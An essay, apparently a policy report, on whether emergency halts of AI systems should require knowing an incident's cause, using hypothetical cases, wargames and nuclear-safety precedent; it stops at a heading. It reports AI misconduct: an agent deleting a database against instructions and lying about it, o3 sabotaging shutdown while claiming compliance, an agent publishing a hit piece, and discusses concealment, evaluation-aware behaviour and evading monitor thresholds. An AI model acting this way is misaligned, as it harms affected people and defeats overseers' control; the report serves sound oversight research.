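# Whether emergency AI halt triggers should depend on attributing an incident's cause

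## What a halt trigger is and what it means to know the cause

An emergency halt is a temporary stop to some or all use of an AI system while something is going wrong. AI developers, lawmakers and researchers have begun to set out when such a halt should happen, but they disagree about whether anyone must first know the cause. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human control should trigger an emergency response.

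In a hypothetical incident, hospitals in four cities lose access to their patient records early on a weekday morning and start turning ambulances away. Within the hour, substations at two power companies disconnect without a dispatcher's order. The hospitals and power companies all use AI agents for routine maintenance. These agents are programs built on a language model that run commands, move files and send messages with little supervision. Engineers find agents issuing thousands of commands on every affected network. Some of the commands look like sabotage and others like attempts at repair. The cause could be a bad software update, a criminal gang, a hostile state, or an agent whose badly worded task led it to do something nobody expected. By nine o'clock two patients have died, and nobody knows the cause of the failures.

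Someone has to decide whether to halt, or stop, the agents. A trigger is a condition that permits or requires a halt once it is met. For example, a written rule might set the trigger at two deaths, or at an agent operating substation controls without permission. Scope is how much the halt stops, from one account or workload to a whole model, provider or sector. The restart condition is what someone must show before the system may run again, which here might be a clean audit of the agents' commands or proof that the failures had another source.

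Policy people have already rehearsed a similar story. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise they ran for the research institute RAND. In the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players, who included current and former US officials, had to advise the president before anyone could name the attacker.

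A halt can be very narrow. Salesforce sells a tool that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would also have regulators consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving work to an earlier version.

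The actual scope of a halt can differ from the scope ordered, though. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that access came back in stages, and that full access returned only after Anthropic had trained a filter against the particular method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government. Few existing rules on stopping AI set conditions for restarting it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) explains that such conditions are needed because lifting containment while the threat remains puts everyone back in the situation they were in before.

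### Three questions inside "the cause"

Attributing an incident's cause means establishing which system acted, who directed it, and whether anyone intended what it did. An investigator can answer any one of these questions while the others stay open.

People who investigate ordinary hacking have long made a similar distinction. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates the machine behind an intrusion, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and warns that identifying one may not identify the next. In Lin's example, attack traffic reaches a US Defense Department computer from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman. Investigators who find her machine still know almost nothing about the man in Greece who was controlling it, or about whom he was working for. The hospital case could easily go the same way, with engineers tracing the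 commands to one agent product by lunchtime but having no idea who had been instructing it.

The reverse also happens. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes among its test cases a cluster of influence campaigns funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, that used generative AI to mass-produce fake news articles. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors identified the cluster without any data from the AI systems.

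Intent can come first as well. Lin notes that some damage is so unlikely to be accidental that investigators presume malice before they have any name to attach to it. (With AI agents the presumption is shakier, since an agent may adopt intermediate goals that its operator never gave it, and its steps towards them can look every bit as deliberate as a burglar's.)

Intent can remain unclear even after nearly everything else about an incident is known. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib, who had rejected its code. At first, outsiders didn't know which model had written the article or who ran the agent. The operator then came forward anonymously and explained that the agent had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator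 denied ordering the attack. In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the article, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. These are the victim's own estimates, but he had the operator's testimony and the agent's configuration file, and still could not be certain.

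The players in the RAND exercise seem to have made the same distinction. They wanted a way to find an AI agent's origin or owner and, separately, a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

Writers disagree about whose intention makes an incident "intended." *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies harm as intentional if the operator sought it and unintentional otherwise, however methodically the agent acted. Gruetzemacher instead considers the AI's intention when classifying loss of control, which means that an AI system operates outside the control of the people responsible for it. Loss of control is "adversarial" when the system itself seeks to undermine human control, and "accidental" when it comes from structural causes, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow. An agent that resists its operator's restrictions to finish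 a task could therefore count as unintentional in one paper and adversarial in the other. For halt triggers, the relevant intention is a person's, because it distinguishes a system acting by itself from a human attacker, meaning a person, group or state that deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.

### What each kind of trigger needs

A severity trigger depends on the amount or speed of harm, such as the number of deaths, the economic loss, or the number of hospitals down within an hour. Hospitals and power companies can supply these figures without any access to the AI. However, early figures are rough, and the harm has to happen before anyone can measure it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, grades loss of control partly by severity. Its lowest grade, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short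 of the higher grades. A rule that required a halt for any event above that grade, based on the harm alone, would be a severity trigger.

A behaviour trigger depends on abnormal conduct by an AI system, such as crossing a security boundary, whether or not harm has followed. The evidence comes from logs and monitoring tools, which mostly belong to the developer or the operator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists conduct of this kind, including AI systems copying their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to external servers and circumventing shutdown mechanisms. Gomez and colleagues want the theft or escape of weights, and any loss of developer control, to be escalated directly to international coordination without proof of harm. They draw on public health, where a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Their proposed rule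 is for raising an alarm, which is a less drastic step than a halt, but the evidence required is the same.

A behaviour trigger still depends partly on attribution if its wording refers to the agent's goals. An engineer can check a log to see whether an agent copied a file to an outside server, but deciding whether it "pursued unintended goals" requires a judgement about its purpose.

Severity triggers and behaviour triggers are both cause-agnostic, meaning that either can be met when nobody knows the cause. An attribution-dependent trigger is met only when there is evidence that an AI system acted outside human direction, which is hard to establish quickly. Investigators need the operator's instructions, a record of the session, the documents and stored memory that the agent drew on, and enough about the account holder to rule out a human attacker. They are partly trying to establish that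 no one told the agent to do it. The evidence can also mislead them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which material planted in a memory shared by several agents passed for misalignment, a fault in the model's own aims.

Acting without direction is also a weaker condition than loss of control. Rathbun's operator had told the agent to answer people without asking first, so it was largely undirected. But the operator could have switched it off at any time, and left it running for six days after the article appeared. Gruetzemacher adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Anyone applying a trigger based on that definition would have to predict whether control could be regained, and at what cost, as well as identify the incident's cause.

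A single trigger can depend on both severity and attribution. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, one ground for a government order would be AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage (severity) and that a developer or operator did not intend (attribution).

Even a cause-agnostic trigger needs some link to a system. Two deaths may satisfy a severity trigger, but someone must still identify what to switch off, since no single switch turns off all AI. Lin points out that hacking victims who want to stop ongoing harm have to identify the instrument causing it. Gomez and colleagues leave the actor's intent out of their criteria because people can rarely determine it when they first sort a report, but their procedure still begins by asking whether AI was a causal factor. It excludes an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed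 that AI was involved.

A narrower halt requires a better link between the incident and a particular system. People who don't know which system acted can still order a halt, but they will tend to order a broader one. If engineers know only that agents were present on the affected networks, they can shut all agents out of those networks or ask for a halt wide enough to include whatever is responsible. If they can match the failures to one agent's commands, they can stop that agent and leave the rest running. A provider that wants to suspend a single account has to find it first. Chocron and colleagues explain that this is hard because the victim sees the harmful traffic but not the account behind it, while the provider sees the account's calls to the model but not what the agent did with the answers.

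### The two errors, and who may pull the trigger

Whoever decides whether to halt AI can stop it needlessly or fail to stop it when a halt would have helped. A false alarm occurs when a trigger's condition is met but halting AI would prevent no harm, regardless of who or what is to blame. If a gang is steering the agents in the hospital case, stopping them still protects patients, so the halt is not a false alarm even though no AI acted on its own. But if an agent caused the blackout by itself and has since finished, halting it may achieve nothing.

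A needless halt harms the people who were relying on the system. In the hospital case, these could include patients, if some of the agents really were repairing the records. A halt with a wide scope also harms every unrelated customer of the same model, as well as the developer, which loses revenue. When a necessary halt doesn't happen, the harm falls mostly on people who had no say in the matter, such as the next patient or the next city on the grid.

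Perez illustrates both errors, failing to halt and halting needlessly, with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at a station near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But a rider who presses it for no reason can injure the people on the steps. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, the models classified roughly 80% as having no stop. A collection of harms leaves out halts of systems that were doing no damage, and a stop was not possible in every case, so this figure does not show that missed halts are more common than needless ones.

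Four kinds of actor might trigger a halt: a developer, an operator, the owner of an affected network, or a government. A developer can suspend an account or withdraw a whole model, and it holds the records of what the model received and produced. Axios reports that at OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and that responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. An operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, can stop it most precisely and knows what instructions it had, but an operator who is also the attacker is unlikely to help. The owner of an affected network can at least shut the agent out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion that the company contained without knowing which model was behind it.

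A government can act across companies, but it has to get most of its evidence from them. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it does harm, and have the least institutional incentive to report it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt after determining that one of the listed incidents had occurred. Perez, writing in October 2026, finds that US law has not yet settled who has the power to halt an AI system or what evidence should trigger a halt.

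There are three main positions on what evidence an emergency halt should require. The first is that severity or abnormal behaviour should be enough, whatever the cause turns out to be. The second is that a halt should require evidence that an AI system acted on its own. The third is that a halt should be triggered regardless of cause, but explaining the cause should be one of the conditions for restarting.

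## The case for halting without knowing the cause

If severe harm or abnormal behaviour is enough to justify a halt, the people in the hospital case can act at nine o'clock, without first finding out whether a gang, a bad update or an agent's own reasoning is behind the commands. Few writers defend this position outright. Gruetzemacher comes close, arguing that a response to loss of control should still work when detection and verification are working poorly, but recommends different responses to different causes. Gomez and colleagues and the Institute for Security and Technology want people to act on warning signs before anyone has confirmed harm, but they are writing about raising alarms and timing interventions, and neither proposes a rule for halts. Their work and the experience of nuclear operators support four arguments for the position.

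### The same harm from different causes

If a hospital's records are locked and an ambulance has to turn back, the patient inside is in the same danger whether a criminal gang or an unsupervised AI agent locked them. The cause matters for deciding whom to prosecute, who should pay and what to repair, but those decisions can wait until the hospital is open again. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe purely by scale, as an event that could kill at least dozens of people or do billions of dollars in damage. The paper lists malicious use and loss of control as two routes to the same outcome.

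Parts of disaster law and health law already allow or require governments to act before they know an event's cause. The US Stafford Act, under which a president can release federal disaster aid, counts any sufficiently damaging fire, flood or explosion as a major disaster "regardless of cause". The only other events it counts as major disasters are natural catastrophes, so a failure of hospital software would not obviously qualify, though it might under the Act's looser category of "emergency". The International Health Regulations (2005), which oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization, define a disease as a harmful illness "irrespective of origin or source". A government must therefore report a suspicious outbreak before it knows whether the germ came from an animal, a laboratory or an attacker.

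However, these laws release money and information, and a mistake usually does little harm, whereas a mistaken halt could take away something people depend on. A halt also still needs some link between the incident and the AI, because if a faulty database update locked the records by itself, stopping the agents won't bring them back.

### Evidence that fails when people need it most

The records that investigators need for attribution are often stored on the systems that failed. Anyone who controls those systems can delete or falsify the evidence, and so can an AI agent. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live production database despite instructions to change nothing. The assistant then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible, which delayed the recovery. That case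 involved one agent and one database, whereas investigators in the hospital case would face agents on every affected network, with records of the agents' actions scattered among hospitals, power companies and AI developers.

A rule that requires evidence of an AI's independence is therefore hardest to satisfy in the incidents that do the most damage. There may also be little time to act. Gruetzemacher warns that some kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

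A large blackout is no easier to attribute than a small one, and the investigators may be working without power. Gruetzemacher also suggests that truly catastrophic events may often be much easier to detect and verify than lesser ones. That seems right about noticing the emergency, since nobody overlooks a blackout across several states, but not about finding its cause.

Damaged records weaken some cause-agnostic triggers too. A missing log hides an agent's abnormal commands as well as who ordered them, so a behaviour trigger may fail for the same reason as an attribution-dependent one. Hospital staff can still count diverted ambulances without the log, so this argument supports severity triggers more strongly than behaviour triggers.

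The problem gets worse if the AI is hiding what it does. A rule that permits a halt only on proof that a system acted on its own would stop a clumsy agent that leaves its plans in a log. It would not stop one that runs its commands through a stolen staff account, because that agent would look like an ordinary human intruder's tool. Under such a rule, the better a system is at concealment, the longer it keeps running.

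Some experiments have produced the behaviour behind this worry. The Institute for Security and Technology recounts tests in which the research group Palisade gave AI models a task and tried to shut down their computing environment partway through. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage rarer, but some models still did it. In some cases, a model's explanation claimed compliance while describing steps meant to prevent the shutdown. An investigator who relied on that explanation could have cleared the model. But these were controlled experiments in which the researchers could see what the models had actually done, so the results are stronger evidence that a model's account of itself is unreliable than that a model can hide from a competent observer.

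Concealment also limits what any halt can achieve. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. A better trigger will not help much if they can't. But if they can stop it only before it has spread or gained resources, waiting for proof of the cause uses up the time when a halt would still work.

### Rules that people can apply under stress

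A halt trigger has to be usable by a tired duty officer. The officer can tell whether four hospitals have lost their records, but engineers, lawyers and philosophers could argue for months about whether the agent acted outside human direction.

Gomez and colleagues show how much depends on the wording. The EU AI Act requires developers to report "serious harm to a person's health", but developers have no scale on which to measure seriousness. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms are easier to apply. They set thresholds such as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a disruption lasting more than 24 hours, or effects in at least two member states. A bank can check most of these on the day, without any theory of what went wrong. (They determine when a firm must report an incident, so they have not had to bear the weight of a decision to shut something down.)

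A clear threshold can still be hard to apply. One threshold in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, is more than $1 billion in property damage, but nobody will have a reliable total on the first morning of an incident. A trigger meant to help people decide quickly needs to use quantities that somebody is already counting, such as hospitals closed or customers without power.

### How late a severity trigger is

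A severity trigger, by design, permits a halt only after harm has reached a set level. If the threshold in the hospital case is two deaths, two patients must die before the system can be halted. That is a grave loss, though when harm grows steadily, the halt may still save everyone who would have died next.

Gomez and colleagues argue for escalating before harm occurs under three conditions: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage it leads to. The third condition matters most for severity triggers, because if the harm occurs where the party with the power to stop the system can't see it, that party may never learn that the threshold has been crossed. For example, when someone copies a model's weights to an outside server, the developer may see the copying but can't see what the thief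 does with them. Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53 for this reason, since it treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage results.

Severity triggers can also miss harm that adds up across many less severe cases. The Grok chatbot produced non-consensual deepfakes at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, but each image might have scored only two or three on the five-point severity scale that Gomez and colleagues used. The incident looked severe only when they counted the images together. In their tests, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm from chatbots reached level four in any single category, even though regulators treated both as serious.

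A severity trigger would fire earlier if it counted diverted ambulances instead of deaths, or if it depended on speed, so that four hospitals failing within an hour would meet it but four in a month would not. Stock exchanges use this kind of rule when they suspend trading after a sharp fall in prices. For harms that always occur at some level, Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for an abnormal change in rate, severity or distribution, much as banks watch fraud losses. But earlier measures will cause more false alarms, because a diverted ambulance is weaker evidence of a catastrophe than a death is.

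### Abnormal behaviour as an earlier trigger

The Institute for Security and Technology provides the most detailed list of behaviours that could trigger a halt before anyone is hurt. It adapted a method that US intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War, when they tracked troop deployments and weapons build-ups to warn of attacks in advance. The institute proposes seven indicators of loss of control and describes signs of each. Without knowing the cause, an engineer could establish much more about some indicators than about others.

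| Indicator | Signs to look for | What an engineer could see without attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Anomalous calls to other software, unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests, attempts to copy data out | Nearly all of it |
| Self-preservation | Resisting deactivation, concealing errors | A disabled shutdown script, but not the reason for disabling it |
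| Model and behaviour drift | Unlogged changes to the model, unexpected shifts in its parameters | The changes, if the engineer works for the developer |
| Deception | Misleading answers, different outputs in tests and in real use | That a statement was false, but not that the system meant to mislead |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Some suspicious conversations, but hardly ever the purpose |
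| Goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal) | Poor results in new settings, success by harmful methods | The results, but only someone who knows the intended goal can interpret them |
| Scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) | Missing or inconsistent reasoning traces, invented justifications | Gaps in the traces, but not the hidden goal |

With little change, the first three indicators could support a trigger that doesn't depend on the cause, but the rule should specify the evidence rather than use the indicators' labels. The institute defines resource acquisition as "autonomous" effort, for instance, which no one can establish from a network log. An agent following a human attacker's instructions would open the same unexpected connections as one acting alone. Those connections would be enough to activate the trigger in either case.

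Scheming and goal misgeneralisation are poor halt triggers because identifying either requires a judgement about the system's purpose. Deception is a less clear case. A false statement to an operator during an emergency might reasonably justify pausing an agent, but language models also often make false statements by mistake.

The institute also defines five warning levels above Level 0, a baseline at which nobody has observed any of the indicators. At Level 1, the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At Level 3, incidents show consistent patterns across different deployments, or two or more indicators occur together in one system. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.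 At Level 5, the means of control have failed, corrective measures don't work, and people are suffering large-scale harm.

Measurable harm first appears at Level 4, which is also where recovery becomes doubtful. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. They can at Level 3, but that ability may be starting to break down at Level 4. Her co-author Mariami Tkeshelashvili adds that in some domains waiting for harm is too dangerous. If they are right about the order of events, a severity trigger would often be met just as halting was becoming difficult, while a behaviour trigger could be met a level or two earlier.

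The order is a forecast, though, and one of the Institute for Security and Technology's examples fits it badly. The coding assistant that deleted the database did measurable harm and tried to conceal it, and the institute counts deception, self-preservation and scheming among the indicators that such cases point to. If any one of the Level 4 conditions is sufficient (the wording leaves this open), a single mishap at one company reached Level 4. Yet the institute calls the incident isolated and quickly contained. Verma says the levels should help policymakers decide when to pause, take stock and intervene, and they may well be useful for judging how worried to be about AI in general. But an engineer can't use them to decide whether to stop a particular agent now, and the table's concrete signs are better for that.

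Those signs, such as an unexpected network connection, can be recognised only against a baseline of normal behaviour. A maintenance agent might issue fifty commands on an ordinary night and five thousand when it installs a large update, so a rule based on volume alone would halt it during every such update. Testing the agent beforehand is of limited help, because the institute reports experiments in which models behaved differently when they inferred that someone was evaluating them. Its working group therefore wants continuous monitoring after deployment. But this monitoring can miss a change in conduct that is slow enough for the baseline to shift along with it.

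Fixed boundaries avoid some of this trouble. If a hospital's agent has no permission to reach a substation, a single attempt to do so is abnormal, and nobody needs a year of data to recognise it. But somebody has to write the permissions beforehand, and narrowly enough that a violation is evidence of a problem.

### What nuclear operators changed after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power offers the best-developed precedent for acting on symptoms before knowing their cause. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down automatically after a fault. Its fuel still needed cooling water, because nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown. But a relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure failed to close, and water escaped for more than two hours.

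The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island explained why the operators failed to work this out. A light in the control room appeared to show that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to pick out the important ones. Several instruments ran off their scales. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind and at one point jammed. The panel displayed the coolant's pressure and temperature but did not directly indicate that the two readings together meant the water was turning to steam.

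Emergency pumps had meanwhile started automatically. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and feared that the whole system was filling with water. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the core uncovered. The commission concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. The operators could therefore have protected the core without finding the leak, but they cut the flow because they misunderstood what was happening.

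In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had already interfered with the same kind of pumps after the same kind of valve stuck open. The plant was running at only 9% power, and the operators closed off the valve's line after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious followed. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it sent no new ones.

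Emergency procedures at the time were mostly event-oriented, meaning that operators had to decide which accident they were having before they could choose a procedure. If they diagnosed it wrongly, they followed the wrong instructions, and if nobody had foreseen the accident, they had none. After 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to reanalyse possible accidents and upgrade their procedures, in NUREG-0737 (1980). Its guidelines for writing the new procedures, NUREG-0899 (1982), called for operators to be able to respond without first diagnosing the event.

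Operators begin a symptom-based procedure when a measurement such as pressure or temperature crosses a set limit. They confirm that the automatic safety systems have started, then check a short list of safety functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction and cooling the core with water. If one of these is failing, they restore it by whatever means the procedure provides and look for the cause as they go. At Three Mile Island, the combination of pressure and temperature would have been a reason to keep the pumps running, whatever the valve's indicator light showed.

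Symptom-based procedures spread widely. Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues write in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State* that all western countries with significant nuclear programmes recognised the benefits of this approach after the accident. NEI Magazine describes such procedures for boiling-water reactors that cover even sequences of events calculated to be very unlikely. Colquhoun and colleagues' own plant, Point Lepreau in Canada, still relied partly on diagnosis. It adopted one set of procedures for accidents whose cause the operators recognise and another for when critical safety measurements go out of bounds. An AI operator could do the same, using a specific plan for a known fault and a general halt for everything else.

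The precedent strongly supports the claim that people under stress diagnose badly and do better when they act on measurable conditions. It gives weaker support to any particular trigger for AI, because engineers know a reactor's safe limits, and nobody has a comparable figure for how many commands an agent may safely issue. Engineers can calculate the temperature at which water boils at a given pressure, and it is the same at every plant. The choice of symptom also matters a great deal, since the operators at Three Mile Island were responding to a symptom, the rising water level, that misled them.

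Even well-chosen symptoms may not show operators what to do. Wood-Leaver and Associates' *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an early 1980s study of the new procedures, concluded that they could work in theory but warned that different accidents may produce similar symptoms, so operators may be unsure what is happening and respond ineffectively. This problem is acute for the agents in the hospital case, because a burst of commands might be sabotage or a repair, and a halt is right only if it is sabotage.

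A reactor also doesn't adapt to the people monitoring it, but a human attacker who learns that 1,000 commands an hour will trigger a halt can issue 900, and a capable AI system might do the same. Gruetzemacher bases the choice of response on this difference. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers modelled on reactor shutdowns and market halts, because the dangerous dynamics stop once the systems are disconnected. For an AI that is working to undermine human control, the recommendation is deliberate, escalating measures that stay in force until people have verified that the threat is gone.

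Responders may not know whether they are facing an accident or a hostile system, so they might have to use the circuit-breaker for both. But Gruetzemacher designs circuit-breakers to reset quickly, which is convenient after an accident but dangerous if a hostile system is still on the network.

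## The case for requiring evidence that an AI acted on its own

The case for an attribution-dependent trigger begins with the fact that many emergency decisions depend on the cause, including the choice between a quickly reset circuit-breaker and a lasting stop. Its supporters can accept the objections about missing logs and tired duty officers and still think an emergency halt is the wrong tool for most of the incidents that seem to call for one.

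In the hospital case, if a faulty update is to blame, the vendor should withdraw it, and the agents may be helping with the repairs. If a criminal gang is to blame, engineers should lock it out of the accounts it stole, and the police should pursue its members. If a hostile state is to blame, the government will also want a diplomatic or military response. Somebody is already responsible for dealing with each of these causes, with powers that predate AI. But if an agent is acting on its own, there is nobody to arrest, deter or negotiate with, and stopping the system may be the only measure left. On this view, officials should reserve the extraordinary power to halt AI for that situation. The AI Kill Switch Act includes part of this idea in one of its grounds for a government order.

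Timing is a problem because the police may take months to find a gang, and its AI agents can keep issuing commands in the meantime.

### Four runs of the RAND exercise

The best evidence that the right response depends on the cause comes from the RAND exercise. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

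The first of the two turns takes place in late 2025 or early 2026, just after the cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are disruptions across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. The players have not identified a culprit, but they discuss military options against suspected states and consider shutting down digital systems.

In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

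The players wanted to know who was responsible mainly because the answer would determine how to deal with China. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation. After a wrong guess, the United States might threaten the country whose help it needed most, or cooperate with the attacker.

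That is a strong argument for attribution before retaliation. It has much less to do with whether to switch anything off, and the players seem to have noticed this themselves. They looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning measures worth taking whoever was responsible. The ones they identified were:

- hardening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems such as command and communications
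- isolating data centres that might be compromised
- devising plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

Isolating a data centre cuts its AI systems off from everyone who uses them, so for those users it is effectively a halt. The players needed some reason to suspect that data centre, but they didn't need to know whether a person was directing the agents there.

Uncertainty also made the players bolder in one respect. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. In every run, they asked about shutting down cyber-physical systems (machines and infrastructure under computer control) in response to the first-turn attack, when they had not identified a culprit. Their doubts were about which systems were most at risk, whether the government could carry out a wide shutdown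 at all, and what the shutdown would do to the economy.

Smith and colleagues conclude that attribution is a key need for shaping international responses, such as diplomacy and retaliation, which the players could barely begin without knowing who or what was responsible. To contain the incident, however, they mostly needed a list of vulnerable systems and someone at each company who could turn them off.

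The exercise is modest evidence even for this. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government principals or staff, and 11 of those took part in the fourth run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The researchers made small changes to the scenario between runs. They drew their findings from notes on the discussions, not from votes, so there is no way to tell how many players would really have isolated a data centre. Every group also began without attribution, which leaves no group that knew the culprit from the start to compare them with. (Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a means of rapid attribution.)

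The roles probably also mattered. People playing the secretary of state will talk about China, while a hospital's security team given the same facts might have spent the two hours deciding which machines to unplug. The researchers had also decided in advance that the culprit would be an out-of-control AI, so the exercise gives no evidence of how often a real attack would have that cause.

### When players were surer who had attacked

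Another set of exercises did vary how much the players knew about the attacker. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three wargames at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senior experts from government, industry and research again played cabinet-level officials, this time after a foreign state's cyberattack on the United States.

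| Attacker in the scenario | Target | Harm | Confidence in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The electrical grid, in midwinter | Millions without heat, a few indirect deaths | Very low |
| China | A water plant in Chicago | Thousands poisoned, some of whom died | Low |
| Iran | The Hoover Dam | Thousands of deaths | High |

In the Iran game, the players moved to military strikes almost at once, but in the other two they held back from retaliating because they were unsure who had attacked. In the Russia game, one private security firm blamed the Russian government and another blamed activist hackers. Some players were willing to accuse Russia anyway, while others thought they could do little in response that day. One player described the predicament as having to "hurry up and wait".

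In all three games, the players agreed that recovery at home came first, and they didn't need to identify the attacker for that. Much the same happened in the RAND exercise, where retaliation waited for attribution while protection went ahead.

However, the games can't show that attribution made the difference, because the attacker whom the players could identify most confidently had also killed the most people and was the one they had least reason to fear. Harding and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want to run more games that isolate each variable. Also, none of the three games was mainly about whether to halt an AI system.

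Most players in every game said the attacker's intent didn't matter, which is a problem for attribution-dependent triggers. A player in the Iran game cared about results and about changing the attacker's calculation of risk. Another, in the China game, argued that anyone who puts lye into drinking water knows that people will die. If officials care so little about intent when they are considering war, it is odd to require evidence of it before they can suspend a piece of software. A defender of the requirement could reply that the players were judging governments, which can be held responsible for foreseeable results whatever they intended, but that there may be no one to hold responsible when an AI agent acts.

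Delay can also be what an attacker wants. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which a simulated Chinese attacker disrupted American ports and logistics. Success was measured less by permanent damage than by the time China gained while leaders in Washington worked out what was happening. A rule requiring those leaders to establish the cause before halting anything would have helped that attacker.

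### Halting the wrong system

A halt does not help the victims if it stops the wrong system. Suppose the gang in the hospital case is using one company's model, but officials see maintenance agents all over the network and shut down the model those agents run on, which belongs to another company. The attack continues, and the hospitals lose the agents that were restoring their records. A rule requiring evidence about the cause would at least make officials connect a system to the attack before halting it.

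Even halting the right system may not stop criminals if they can switch to another. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with few safeguards. The government's leverage over FlowGPT's developer doesn't extend to copies of the new model on criminals' own computers. By then, halting FlowGPT would badly disrupt its honest users but barely hinder the criminals.

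This supports finding out which system is doing the harm and whether the attacker has a substitute, but not requiring evidence that the system acted on its own. People were behind the FlowGPT attacks from the beginning, and the officials still considered restricting access to the model. Under a strict attribution-dependent trigger, the government could not have ordered a halt in the first turn, when it still had leverage, because the culprit was human.

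The European sessions show two more problems with a demanding standard of evidence. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Having to decide whether the AI acted on its own would give them more to debate. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. A developer that wanted to keep its model running would have a strong reason to blame a human. The government that had funded the developer might be glad to believe it, since acting against the company would mean admitting its own mistake.

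### A ground that a court can review

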